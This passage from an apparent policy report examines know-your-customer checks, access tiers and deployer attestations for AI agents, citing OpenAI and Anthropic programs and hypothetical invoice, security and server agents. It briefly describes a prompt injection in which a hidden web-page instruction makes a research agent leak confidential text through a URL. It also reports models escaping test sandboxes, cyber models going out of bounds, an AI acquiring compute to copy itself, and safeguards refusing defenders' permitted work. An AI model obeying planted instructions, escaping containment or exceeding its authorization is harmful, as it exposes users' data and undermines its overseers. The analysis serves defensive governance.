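The clause can also serve as evidence of fault. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out to product teams that a customer or their own legal department can now cite the explicit text against them. Fenwick's *Building Responsible AI Agents* advises companies to build audit logs and escalation paths into their agents, and suggests that future disputes may depend partly on the steps a company documented. A court might treat a skipped review as negligence. This legal risk may motivate a cautious deployer more than the risk of suspension does.

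Both replies depend on someone finding out. In the best-documented recent case of enforcement, the developer could detect the breach itself. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in September that it had broken up a coordinated campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning to train another model. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern from more than 4,000 accounts, and it later linked more than 15,000 users to the campaign. It suspended or restricted accounts and tightened its sign-up checks. The suspensions show that OpenAI can act against thousands of accounts within days when a breach is visible in its traffic and threatens its business. A recruiter who skips reviews leaves no such pattern and does not threaten OpenAI's business.

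The people affected by a decision are the most likely to notice a breach of an approval duty. An applicant who learns that AI took part in her rejection has a reason to ask who reviewed it, and to complain if nobody can answer. Without disclosure, few people would know there was a review to ask about. But Anthropic expressly allows deployers to leave its name and the model's out of the disclosure. The applicant can complain to the employer, or to a regulator if one has jurisdiction, but she has no way of knowing which developer's policy the employer broke. Requiring deployers to name the developer, or to link to its reporting page, would place very little burden on them and would give the developer a source of information that doesn't depend on the deployer's honesty. Some deployers would object because their competitors could also learn which model they use.

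## Identity checks on API customers

If a rejected job applicant complains to a developer about an employer's hiring agent, the developer can use the complaint only if it can work out which account belongs to the employer. It may know little more about an API customer than an email address and a payment card. In a *know-your-customer (KYC) check*, the seller verifies who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do, both before and during service. Banks must do this by law, and researchers, officials and developers have adapted the idea to AI.

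### What a check asks of a small deployer

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts the banks' procedure to companies that rent out computing power. The table applies the same steps to the invoice firm. The two-minute figure for the photo check comes from Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026), which covered a check on individual users. The other times are rough guesses that assume the firm has its papers in order.

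| Step | What the invoice firm does | What the developer learns about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Enters its legal name, address, registration number and directors (half an hour) | Nothing |
| Verify documents | Uploads proof of incorporation; an employee photographs a passport and takes a selfie (two minutes if it works the first time) | Nothing |
| Find the real owners | Names everyone who controls the firm or owns at least 25% of it (an hour, or weeks if a fund holds shares) | Nothing |
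| Screen against lists | Nothing, unless a name resembles one on a sanctions list | Nothing |
| Record the purpose | Describes what it will use the model for (ten minutes) | What the firm says the agent does |
| Assign a risk level | Answers further questions if the level is high | More detail, for high-risk customers only |
| Repeat | Updates its answers, perhaps once a year | Whether the agent's use still fits the description |

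A developer could complete the first four steps without learning that the firm runs an agent. Those steps are more useful against the security company, if it is a front for criminals. A criminal can register a company with a clean name, but the company must still have an owner. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition of an owner, which covers anyone with substantial control or at least 25% of the ownership. Five partners with 20% each would fall below the 25% threshold, so the developer would have to judge which of them has substantial control.

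Egan and Heim expected companies to supply details of identity and ownership easily, since they already give them to their banks. They thought the stated purpose would be harder to verify, because cloud providers often can't see what customers do with rented machines. A model developer can verify it more easily. If an account registered for paying invoices starts sending requests with a network-scanning tool, an automated check could detect the mismatch. It would also flag honest changes, such as when the firm's programmer adds a tool for answering suppliers' emails and forgets to update the form.

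Information about the agent should matter most in setting the risk level. But the high-risk signs that Egan and Heim suggest are mostly about the customer's country, funding and demand for computing power. Someone applying their list to agents would have to add signs such as the agent's permission to act without approval.

### From cloud computing to model APIs

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require checks on customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. US export controls restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use the same chips through the cloud. Renting also gives the seller more control than exporting chips, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time.

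Their threshold would be a total number of computing operations, initially set at about the level used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached. The provider could work out the total from the chip-hours it bills for, without looking at the customer's data. The scheme deliberately excludes running finished models, which is what API customers pay for.

A training threshold exempts small businesses almost automatically. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, and a firm that builds an agent to process invoices won't spend anywhere near that on training. No comparable figure separates dangerous API customers from harmless ones, since a security company's agent could do far more damage than the invoice agent on a smaller monthly bill.

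In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule based on similar ideas. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal rested on executive orders from 2021 and 2023. In January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule, President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which was the basis for the reporting requirement. It is unclear whether the department will finish the rule. Even a final rule would have done little about deployers, because Commerce wrote it for rented computing infrastructure rather than access to a finished model, and it didn't cover American customers.

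Later proposals have often kept the focus on training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists know-your-customer (KYC) checks on buyers of computing power among eleven mechanisms for halting large training runs.

Two members of Congress announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September 2026 but had not formally introduced it by mid-September. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would request guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, on how organizations should track agents, verify their builders and monitor their actions. Under such guidelines, developers would still be free to decide whether to check anyone's identity.

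### Which agents should trigger a check

Egan and Heim would require identity checks based on computing power, while the Commerce proposal would require them based on foreign nationality. As WLRN describes it, the Stop Rogue AI Act covers agents in general and doesn't specify how autonomous an agent must be for its guidelines to apply. A developer that wanted to check only customers with highly autonomous agents could choose among at least four triggers, and each has problems.

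Run length is the most direct measure of autonomy, but a threshold based on it would cover the invoice agent, which works for hours every night. A deployer could also stay under the threshold by stopping the agent every 50 minutes and restarting it with its notes saved.

Spending is easy to measure because the developer bills customers, but it identifies large customers rather than dangerous ones, and customers can split their purchases. Egan and Heim describe how people split cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 threshold at which American banks must file a report, a practice known as structuring. They expected some AI companies to split large projects in the same way. If spending above $5,000 a month triggered a check, a customer with a $12,000 project could avoid it by dividing the project evenly among three accounts.

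The number of agents running in parallel is a better indicator of possible damage, since a thousand agents can probe a thousand networks at once. But a company that answers customers' questions for several airlines might also run a thousand agents on a busy day.

Tool permissions are probably the best first trigger for identity checks because they are closest to the harm. A tool that scans networks would trigger a check, but one that looks up orders wouldn't. This depends on deployers describing their tools honestly, so the number of agents running in parallel could serve as a second trigger for deployers who hide what a tool does behind a vague name.

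Whatever the trigger, the developer should apply it to all accounts with the same owner, or customers will split their agents among several accounts. The developer therefore has a practical reason to ask small customers who owns them, even though the answer gives it no other information about their agents. Linking accounts by owner doesn't stop a customer from splitting its work among several developers. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch such customers, but warn that US antitrust law may restrict this.

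### What OpenAI and Anthropic check now

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity checks for organizations seeking access to advanced models and extra features, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). According to OpenAI's current instructions, *API Organization Verification*, some products require a check on the business, some a check on an individual, and some both.

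For the business check, an organization gives its legal name, address, contact details and, if asked, a tax or registration number. It may also have to describe its activities or intended use. OpenAI may compare the answers with official registers and screen the organization for risk. For the identity check, a person shows a physical government ID from a supported country and may have to take a selfie.

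This covers most of the steps in the table. But the instructions don't include a question about who owns the business or a schedule for repeating the check. An organization that fails the check can also keep the access it already has. The check therefore controls access to particular models and features, and an agent that doesn't need them can run on an unverified account. OpenAI separately vets customers for its cybersecurity tier.

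Anthropic's best-known identity rule is in its privacy policy, which has said since 8 July 2026 that the company may ask users to confirm their age or identity. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the change to consumer accounts and expressly excludes the Claude Developer Platform, through which businesses use the API. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reported that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the checks were for a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, so that they could appeal. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) suggested that another motive was to restore two models that the US government had blocked for foreign users, whom Anthropic had no immediate way to identify.

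Anthropic does have a check for organizations, which received less attention. *Identity verification on Claude* describes gradually introducing identity and business checks "for a few use cases". An organization provides its legal name, address and registration number, and its representative provides a photo ID and possibly a selfie. The instructions don't specify which capabilities lead to a check. They also include no questions about the organization's owners or what it will use Claude for, so Anthropic would learn nothing about the agent from the process.

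Anthropic may still be able to ask for more under its contracts. Its terms for customers using Claude on Google's cloud required them to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and their use of the service (Anthropic, 2024).

### The fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) illustrates what can get past weak checks. The company accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into their own models. The accounts exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude, although Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access in China. A single network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

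These are Anthropic's own figures. The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions too.

The average account had about 670 exchanges. If the invoice agent handled 40 invoices a night with five exchanges each, it would pass that number on the fourth night. A per-account spending or volume trigger would therefore have missed many of these accounts, unless it was low enough to catch the invoice firm too.

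Anthropic responded partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups. It didn't say how many of the fraudulent accounts, if any, had passed a document check. So the case is strong evidence that easy sign-up fails against an organized opponent, but it provides little evidence of how a full KYC check would have performed. It is also unclear how a full check would have performed against the July 2026 campaign targeting OpenAI, described earlier. OpenAI already verified organizations by then, but customers could use many of its services without being verified.

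A full check would at least have made the accounts more expensive. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organization. Under that rule, 24,000 verified accounts would require 24,000 people or convincing forgeries. If each borrowed identity cost $100, the identities alone would cost $2.4 million. A large company might pay that, but many criminal groups wouldn't.

Identity checks work better against misuse that needs many accounts, such as copying a model through a huge number of exchanges, than against one dangerous agent. Someone who wants to attack a single hospital may need only one account, which costs $100.

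### Privacy and exclusion

A business check also requires personal information from an employee. The invoice firm's programmer might have to hand over her passport details and a picture of her face so that her employer can pay its bills. Anthropic says that Persona, an outside company, holds the ID images and selfies, and that Anthropic can view them when necessary but doesn't use them to train models. CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users* reported that, under Anthropic's consumer policy, the data can include a template of the user's facial geometry. Unlike a password, a face can't be changed after a leak. SC Media noted that users had already criticized how long Persona keeps data.

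Business secrets are at risk too. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* warns that descriptions of a company's cybersecurity work could reveal its clients' unfixed security flaws. A developer that collected these descriptions from thousands of customers would hold a list of targets that a thief or dishonest employee could use. Developers could reduce this danger by asking for less detail. If a security company writes "We test clients' networks with their permission," the developer can assign it a high risk level without recording the clients' names.

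The Cato Institute also doubts that the checks would identify criminals. It gives the example of a tester for a rural hospital system and a ransomware gang member who type the same request. Cato argues that honest customers would explain their purpose truthfully and criminals would pretend to be honest, so a check would "filter for candor, more so than criminality". It adds that banks' checks on their customers have achieved little for their cost.

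The example also supports the case for identity checks, however. If the two requests are identical, the developer can tell them apart only by using information about the customer. It could call the hospital and ask whether it had hired a tester, so the gang would have to fake a hospital as well as a tester. These calls take staff time, so a developer could make them for a few hundred high-risk customers but hardly for everyone with an API account. The Cato Institute itself accepts KYC checks in narrow cases, such as early access to the most capable systems.

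Wider checks would also turn away honest customers. Suppose a developer has 100,000 API customers, of whom 100 are malicious, and its check stops 90% of the malicious customers and wrongly stops 2% of the rest. The check would stop 90 malicious customers and about 2,000 honest ones. A small company, without a large company's lawyers to sort out the mistake, may lose the customer it was building the agent for.

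Small and foreign builders face particular problems. Under OpenAI's rule, a freelancer who builds agents for five small clients can verify only one of them with her own ID, so the other four must each find someone else to verify them. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a solo developer described being locked out after submitting a Taiwanese ID in Chinese for an account in English. The developer then changed the account to match a passport but couldn't try again. The developer's claim is unconfirmed, but it fits OpenAI's statement that nobody can manually override a verification result. OpenAI also doesn't explain individual decisions, so an honest applicant may not know what to correct.

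Some of Egan and Heim's signs of high risk could have a similar effect. They include a director's current affiliation with a research institution in a "country of concern" and internet addresses located there. These signs may help find a company acting for a foreign military, but they would also draw attention to a startup whose founder still teaches at a university in Shanghai.

### Verified customers with careless agents

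Even a perfect identity check would not make an agent safer. The invoice firm is a real company with real owners, so it would pass every step. Its agent could still send forty mistaken payments in one night, because it has no limit on the night's total and an identity check doesn't test for one. Most deployers are probably honest, so carelessness may well cause more of their agents' accidents than bad intentions do.

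Verification helps more after something has gone wrong. The developer can contact a named person at the firm, and if it bans the firm, it can recognize the same owners when they open another account. If the attacker in the Spanish data breach described earlier used an API account, verification might have given investigators a name. Some deployers may also be more careful if they know they can be identified, though this effect will be weak for a firm that doesn't know its agent has a problem.

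### Giving agents an identity

A developer learns from a KYC check who holds an account, but the other companies that an agent deals with don't see the result. When the invoice agent sends a payment order, the bank may not know that it came from an agent. A supplier who receives an email from the agent can't easily find out who is responsible for it. The paper *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes shared systems that would let outsiders link an action to a particular agent, its user or another responsible party.

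Either the customer or the agent can be identified without the other. One verified customer might run fifty agents, each with different tools, and the developer's KYC file would be the same for all of them. An agent built on an open-weight model could have an identity that a bank accepts even though no developer has checked its owner.

Sumsub (2026), an identity-checking company, sells identity checks for agents under the name Know Your Agent. In January it began linking automated systems to a verified person. In October it added software that sits between an agent and a company's data and applies that company's rules. For example, if an agent tries to approve an invoice above a certain amount, the software can require a liveness check, a camera test to confirm that a real, authorized person is present. This description comes from a press release, which gives no results.

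A single risky action triggers Sumsub's check, so there is no need to classify whole customers as safe or dangerous. The invoice firm could let small payments through and require a live person for anything over $3,000. But the finance manager would have to approve larger payments at two in the morning or let them wait. The camera would confirm that she was there, but not that she had read the invoice.

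Criminals will leave identities off their agents, so agent identities offer protection only if banks, websites and other companies refuse or restrict agents without them. These companies may hesitate to do so while most honest agents have no identity either.

In a 2023 footnote, Egan and Heim considered a related problem, an AI system that tries to acquire more computing power for itself, for instance to make copies. They suggested that sellers confirm that every buyer is a legitimate legal entity. That would stop an agent from opening an account in its own name, but not from using the verified account of the firm it works for, and a business agent often already has the password.

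## Access tiers for agentic features

A developer can also use identity checks to decide how much of a model's ability a customer gets. Every customer starts with the default safeguards. Those who meet set conditions can move to an *access tier* that offers a stronger model or reduced safeguards, which lead to fewer refusals. Policy researchers call the general idea *differential access*, meaning that defenders should get a dangerous capability sooner than likely attackers, or in a fuller form.

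Developers have built such tiers mainly for cybersecurity, where an honest tester and a criminal may type the same request, as in the Cato Institute's example.

### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI's program started in early 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of Daybreak, the company's range of security products. In April, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Since August, the program has had two tiers above the standard service. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analyzing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for authorized attacks, such as penetration testing, in which a hired team breaks into a system to find its weaknesses.

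OpenAI's screening system may block a request for hacking help, or the model itself may decline it. At launch, the Blue tier removed the screening from OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Red tier gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separate model trained to decline less often. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) compares them on the company's own set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue therefore adds almost nothing for advanced attacks, though the test doesn't measure how much it helps with the defensive work it is meant for.

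The tiers also differ in which models they cover. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI listed the following:

| Models | Standard | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red | Fewer refusals |
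| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

A defender with only Blue has to choose between the newest models and fewer refusals. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

The looser safeguards are off by default at every level, so OpenAI's approval of an organization doesn't turn them on. After approval, an owner of the organization's account has to turn the tier on for a particular project, which has its own access key and can't be the account's default project. The software also has to specify the tier in each request. The security company described earlier could turn on Red for its testing agent and leave it off for its website chatbot, so a visitor who tricked the chatbot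 would still face the standard safeguards.

Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Blue, but normally only organizations can get Red. Applicants may have to describe their security work and pass the identity checks described earlier. Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan and sign in with a hardware security key, a physical device that is much harder to steal remotely than a password. For GPT-6 Cyber, an organization must also send its requests from approved network addresses and, if it uses zero data retention, set up a safeguard called Private Safety Processing.

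Most of these security conditions guard against account theft. An attacker who can't pass the vetting has a reason to steal the account of someone who passed, and more reason the more features the tier unlocks.

### Who may build products on a tier

OpenAI doesn't let ordinary Daybreak customers resell their access, embed it in a product or use it for customer-facing traffic. Without that rule, one approved company could pass the looser model on to thousands of people whom OpenAI had never checked.

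Under the rule, the security company's staff may test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorization, but they may not build a website where clients type in their own instructions for the agent. It is less clear whether a paid test for a client counts as a "customer-facing workflow". OpenAI directs companies with such workflows to its Daybreak Partner Program.

The program allows two arrangements, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*. In a managed service, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the client receives the result. In a product integration, the partner builds the model into a limited workflow that gives customers selected outputs. Sophos, for example, uses OpenAI's cyber models to check whether an attacker could exploit a weakness in a client's system, and its analysts review the proposed fix. The client does not get the model itself in either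 case, as OpenAI explained in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), which named 16 partners.

Safeguards can include a defined testing scope, logging and human oversight, but no fixed set applies to every partner, as Help Net Security pointed out in *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026). A hospital that hires two partners might therefore get human review of the agent's actions from one and only logs from the other.

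Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has more specific rules than OpenAI's equivalent. It requires a separate approval for each service or product, signed off by a company officer. A managed service qualifies if the company's staff review everything before the customer sees it. A product can qualify for the lowest tier if customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, and if Anthropic can retain the data. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers write prompts. A small security firm can tell from these rules whether its product might qualify, whereas OpenAI asks it to submit an interest form and wait to hear whether its workflow is a good fit.

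### Glasswing and the Mythos models

Anthropic at first admitted far fewer customers. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. According to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*, these were 12 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and around 40 other organizations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic added 150 more in June, including power, water and healthcare companies. That brought the total to about 200.

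Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it had not released the model generally because it believed no developer yet had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber abilities. The safeguards also have to be precise, because blocking every request that could help an attacker would block much of a defender's work.

OpenAI dealt with a similar risk by relying more on verification, offering GPT-5.5 to the public with standard safeguards and to verified defenders with looser ones. The difference in policy doesn't seem to reflect a large difference in ability. IDM reported tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert-level hacking exercises and Anthropic's Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. In a simulated attack on a company network, Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. Anthropic's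 restrictions therefore limited access to Mythos, but they couldn't keep that level of ability scarce for long.

Later in June, Anthropic split one model into two products. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards that limited its answers on cybersecurity. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, initially for Glasswing members. The US government's block on foreign users, mentioned earlier, followed within days, and Anthropic disabled both models for its customers. NDTV Profit (2026) reported that the government appeared to fear that users could get around the public version's safeguards, while Anthropic called the weaknesses it had been shown minor. Vetting customers for a less restricted tier provides little protection if users can bypass the safeguards on the tier below it.

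On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its older program for verified security teams and opened three tiers to applicants:

- Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. It is open to individuals as well as organizations, and Anthropic aims to decide in two days.
- Red Team Access adds authorized penetration testing. Only organizations can apply, and each can give access to at most 75 people.
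- Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews applicants in collaboration with the US government and limits each organization to 25 users.

Glasswing members move into Specialized Access. If all of the roughly 200 members used their full allowance of users, about 5,000 people would have the version with the fewest cyber blocks.

### From subject to autonomy

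Both companies set their access tiers by subject. Anthropic's tiers change only its cyber safeguards, so a verified penetration tester who asks about dangerous biology gets the same refusals as anyone else. Neither company's tiers limit how long an agent may run or how many a customer may run at once.

OpenAI's closest equivalent is an automatic reviewer in Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer evaluates actions that need elevated permissions and can block those likely to be destructive. OpenAI "strongly" encourages Daybreak customers to use the reviewer instead of giving the agent full access, but announced no requirement.

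Vetting the customer doesn't ensure that the agent stays within its instructions. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports OpenAI's finding that, without deployment safety instructions, GPT-5.6 Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. If a security company's tests resembled those runs, 1,000 tests would produce about 55 violations with the older model and probably one or none with the newer. Although OpenAI measured these rates itself, the older model's rate is a good reason to limit what an approved customer's agent can do.

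Shavit and colleagues proposed some suitable limits, such as periodic pauses, but as good practice rather than conditions of access. The table shows how a developer might turn similar limits into tiers. The scheme is hypothetical and the numbers are illustrative.

| Limit | Basic | Extended | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run without a person | 1 hour | 12 hours | 7 days |
| Agents running at once | 20 | 100 | Agreed with the developer |
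| Money the agent can spend | None | $25,000 a day | Agreed with the developer |
| Write access to outside systems | None | Named systems, through tools that each do one thing | Administrator rights on named systems |
| How a customer qualifies | Automatically | Describes its tools and confirms that it can stop the agent | The developer's staff review the agent, and the customer names a person on call |

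An agent would need the lowest tier that satisfies all four of its limits.

A consultancy's read-only research agent spends 40 minutes reading web pages and the firm's own files, then writes a summary. It fits the Basic tier, so the consultancy wouldn't have to apply. But an attacker could hide an instruction on a web page telling the agent to copy confidential text into the address of the next page it opens, which would send the text to the attacker. The developer might therefore have to treat open web access as write access whenever an agent can also read private files.

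The invoice agent pays bills overnight, so it needs the Extended tier. The daily limit would cut the most it could pay by mistake in one night from nearly $200,000 to $25,000. If a fraudster tried to get it to send $4,900 to the same account thirty times, the limit would stop it after the fifth payment. At the end of the month, though, $60,000 in genuine bills might fall due on one night, and the finance manager would have to approve most of them by hand.

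**An agent that administers servers.** A web-hosting company's agent installs updates on 300 servers. One wrong command could take 300 customers offline, and the agent's administrator rights put it in the Full tier. Judged only by run time and spending, it looks safer than the invoice agent, because each run takes five minutes and spends no money. The developer's reviewers could ask the company to have the agent update ten servers and wait for a check that they still work before continuing, so that a bad update would affect ten servers instead of 300.

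Tiers based on subject don't account for how many systems an agent can affect, and the server agent is the clearest example. Anthropic tells customers that they can use its generally available models to patch known issues, so the hosting company needs no special approval. But a researcher who wants to test an exploit on a single isolated computer may have to apply for Defense Access.

### What the developer could enforce

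A developer could easily impose some of these limits. It can cap the number of simultaneous requests from a project and read the list of tools that comes with each request. It could also stop replying when the payments its model proposes reach $25,000, although it would have to keep a running total across requests.

Write access is harder to classify because a general "run command" tool can read a file or erase a disk. A cautious developer could treat any such tool as administrator access unless the customer replaces it with narrower ones. This would give honest customers a reason to describe their tools precisely, but it would also put ordinary coding agents in the Full tier, since they routinely run commands.

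An exception for agents in a sandbox (an isolated environment from which they can't reach other systems) would solve much of this problem. The developer can check a sandbox it hosts, but if the customer hosts it, the developer has to rely on what the customer reports. Sandboxes can also fail. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), OpenAI's own models escaped from its internal test environments during the summer.

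### Costs for defenders and the reduction in exposure

The existing cyber tiers provide some evidence of how restricting access can hinder legitimate users. Defenders had been facing high refusal rates across frontier models when OpenAI introduced Blue and Red, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Approval didn't always help, since GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had reserved for vetted customers, completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in the test described above. Anthropic warns that its approved customers may still find permitted work blocked.

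Anthropic's access tiers differ sharply in how much hacking they allow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten multistage hacking challenges. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

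These results are good evidence that the default safeguards stop open requests for hacking help, but weaker evidence that they reduce attacks, because a criminal could disguise the request, split it into innocent-looking parts or use another model. They also mean that once a customer has Red Team Access, almost all the protection comes from the vetting and whatever monitoring follows. On its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI says it doesn't expect the extra information it collects to prevent all misuse.

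Delays harm security work more than most businesses, because attacks can happen while an application is under review. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks but says high demand is slowing reviews. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait, which helps a company that has to investigate a break-in but not one with a penetration test due before the review ends.

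Those without access may also miss a large benefit. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July. Anthropic, which supplied the figure, thinks the true impact was at least five times higher. The partners could probably have found some of those flaws with weaker models, so the number overstates what everyone else lost by being excluded. Still, a regional hospital with no access in April had to wait while potential attackers' tools improved. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reported that some researchers also complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

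Clear admission criteria can reduce the burden on legitimate applicants without lowering the standard. For Red Team Access, Anthropic publishes the evidence it accepts from a testing firm, such as a recognized accreditation or recent credit for reporting a vulnerability. A smaller firm without any of these can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. An eight-month-old firm with no such record can at least see why its application is likely to fail. Anthropic can check much of the evidence with the body that issued it, so publishing the list does little to help an impostor.

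OpenAI's published criteria are vaguer, and include "risk considerations" and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. Rejected individuals get neither an explanation nor a manual override, as with OpenAI's general identity checks. OpenAI also removed some individuals' Blue access after a technical error in its verification process, then told them to reapply with no guarantee of getting it back.

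A mistake like that would be worse in a scheme based on autonomy. A security researcher who loses access to Blue can still use the standard model, but the invoice firm's agent might suddenly stop paying suppliers. A developer would need to give notice before moving an honest customer to a lower tier, and suspend access immediately only when there are signs of an attack.

Changes made to agents after approval are probably a bigger obstacle to review than staff time. If 10,000 of a developer's customers needed the Full tier and each review took two hours, the work would take 20,000 hours, or about eleven full-time reviewers for a year. But if the hosting company connects its server agent to a billing system a week after approval, the reviewers will not have assessed the agent now in use. Reviewing every change would make customers wait each time, so the developer would probably have to let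 them make small changes themselves and review only those that give the agent new write access.

It seems sensible to start with the Full tier and limit it to agents with administrator rights or authority over large sums. Those agents can do the most damage in a single run, and their operators are more likely to have someone who can answer a reviewer's questions. For the invoice firm, a default spending limit that it can raise with a short form would provide much of the benefit with little burden.

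## Attestations by deployers and how they can be checked

Developers could keep up with changes to approved agents by collecting *attestations*, signed statements by deployers about what their agents do and which safeguards they run. A deployer would update its statement when its agent changed, so the developer would get newer information without repeating the whole review. Exporters collect similar promises from buyers of sensitive goods. (Accountants use "attestation" for something stronger, a report in which an independent examiner gives an opinion on a client's claims.)

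### An attestation for the invoice agent

The form below is hypothetical, as are the firm's answers.

| Item | The firm's statement | What the developer can check without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pays suppliers' invoices that match an open order | Whether the requests look like invoice processing |
| Tools and permissions | "Look up order" (read only) and "send payment" (one bank account) | The tools' names and descriptions, but not the software behind them |
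| Spending limit | $5,000 per payment; no limit on the night's total | The payments the model proposes, but not the limit in the firm's code |
| Human approval | None before payment; the finance manager reads a summary each morning | Nothing |
| Tests | 200 old invoices, 20 of them altered to show a false account number; the agent paid two of the 20 | Perhaps the test requests, but not how the firm scored them |
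| Logs | Every tool call and bank reply, kept for a year | Its own record of recent requests, if it keeps one |
| Person who can stop the agent | The programmer, by phone; nobody when she is on vacation | Nothing |
| Changes | The firm reports new tools, higher limits and removed approval steps before using them | New tools, once they appear in requests |

The spending row may be the most useful one. The programmer may never have thought about a nightly total before seeing it on the form, and she could add one in an afternoon. So the form would help a careless but honest firm even if nobody at the developer read it.

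The duty to report changes needs a cutoff. If 100,000 customers each edited a prompt every week and reported every edit, the developer would receive 5.2 million reports a year. Requiring reports only for changes to tools, limits and approval steps would avoid most of these, but some prompt edits matter just as much. If a customer changes "pay invoices that match an order" to "pay invoices that roughly match an order", the agent will pay different invoices, but the customer won't have to report the change.

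### What an unchecked signature is worth

Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, used to rely mostly on manufacturers' own claims. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, reported that it had invented four companies and submitted 20 fake products to the program. Energy Star certified 15 of them, including a gasoline-powered alarm clock. It rejected two and never responded about the other three. The program began requiring independent certification in 2011.

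The investigators set out to deceive, so the 75% success rate shows how easily a liar could succeed, not how often real manufacturers lied. That is still a reason to doubt attestations from high-risk customers. If the security company described earlier is a front for criminals, it will falsely attest that it tests only clients' networks.

Supporters of attestations can reply that even an unaudited statement establishes who is responsible. After a night of mistaken payments, the invoice firm couldn't claim that nobody had decided to run the agent without a nightly limit, because a named person had signed a form saying it would run without one. Shavit and colleagues wanted at least one accountable party for each direct harm, and a signature helps identify one. This argument is good for companies with assets and a reputation to lose, but weak for a shell company that can disappear. A signature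 can also put the blame on the wrong person if the programmer signs, since she may have asked for an approval step and been refused by her manager. A company officer should therefore sign, as Anthropic already requires for products in its cyber program.

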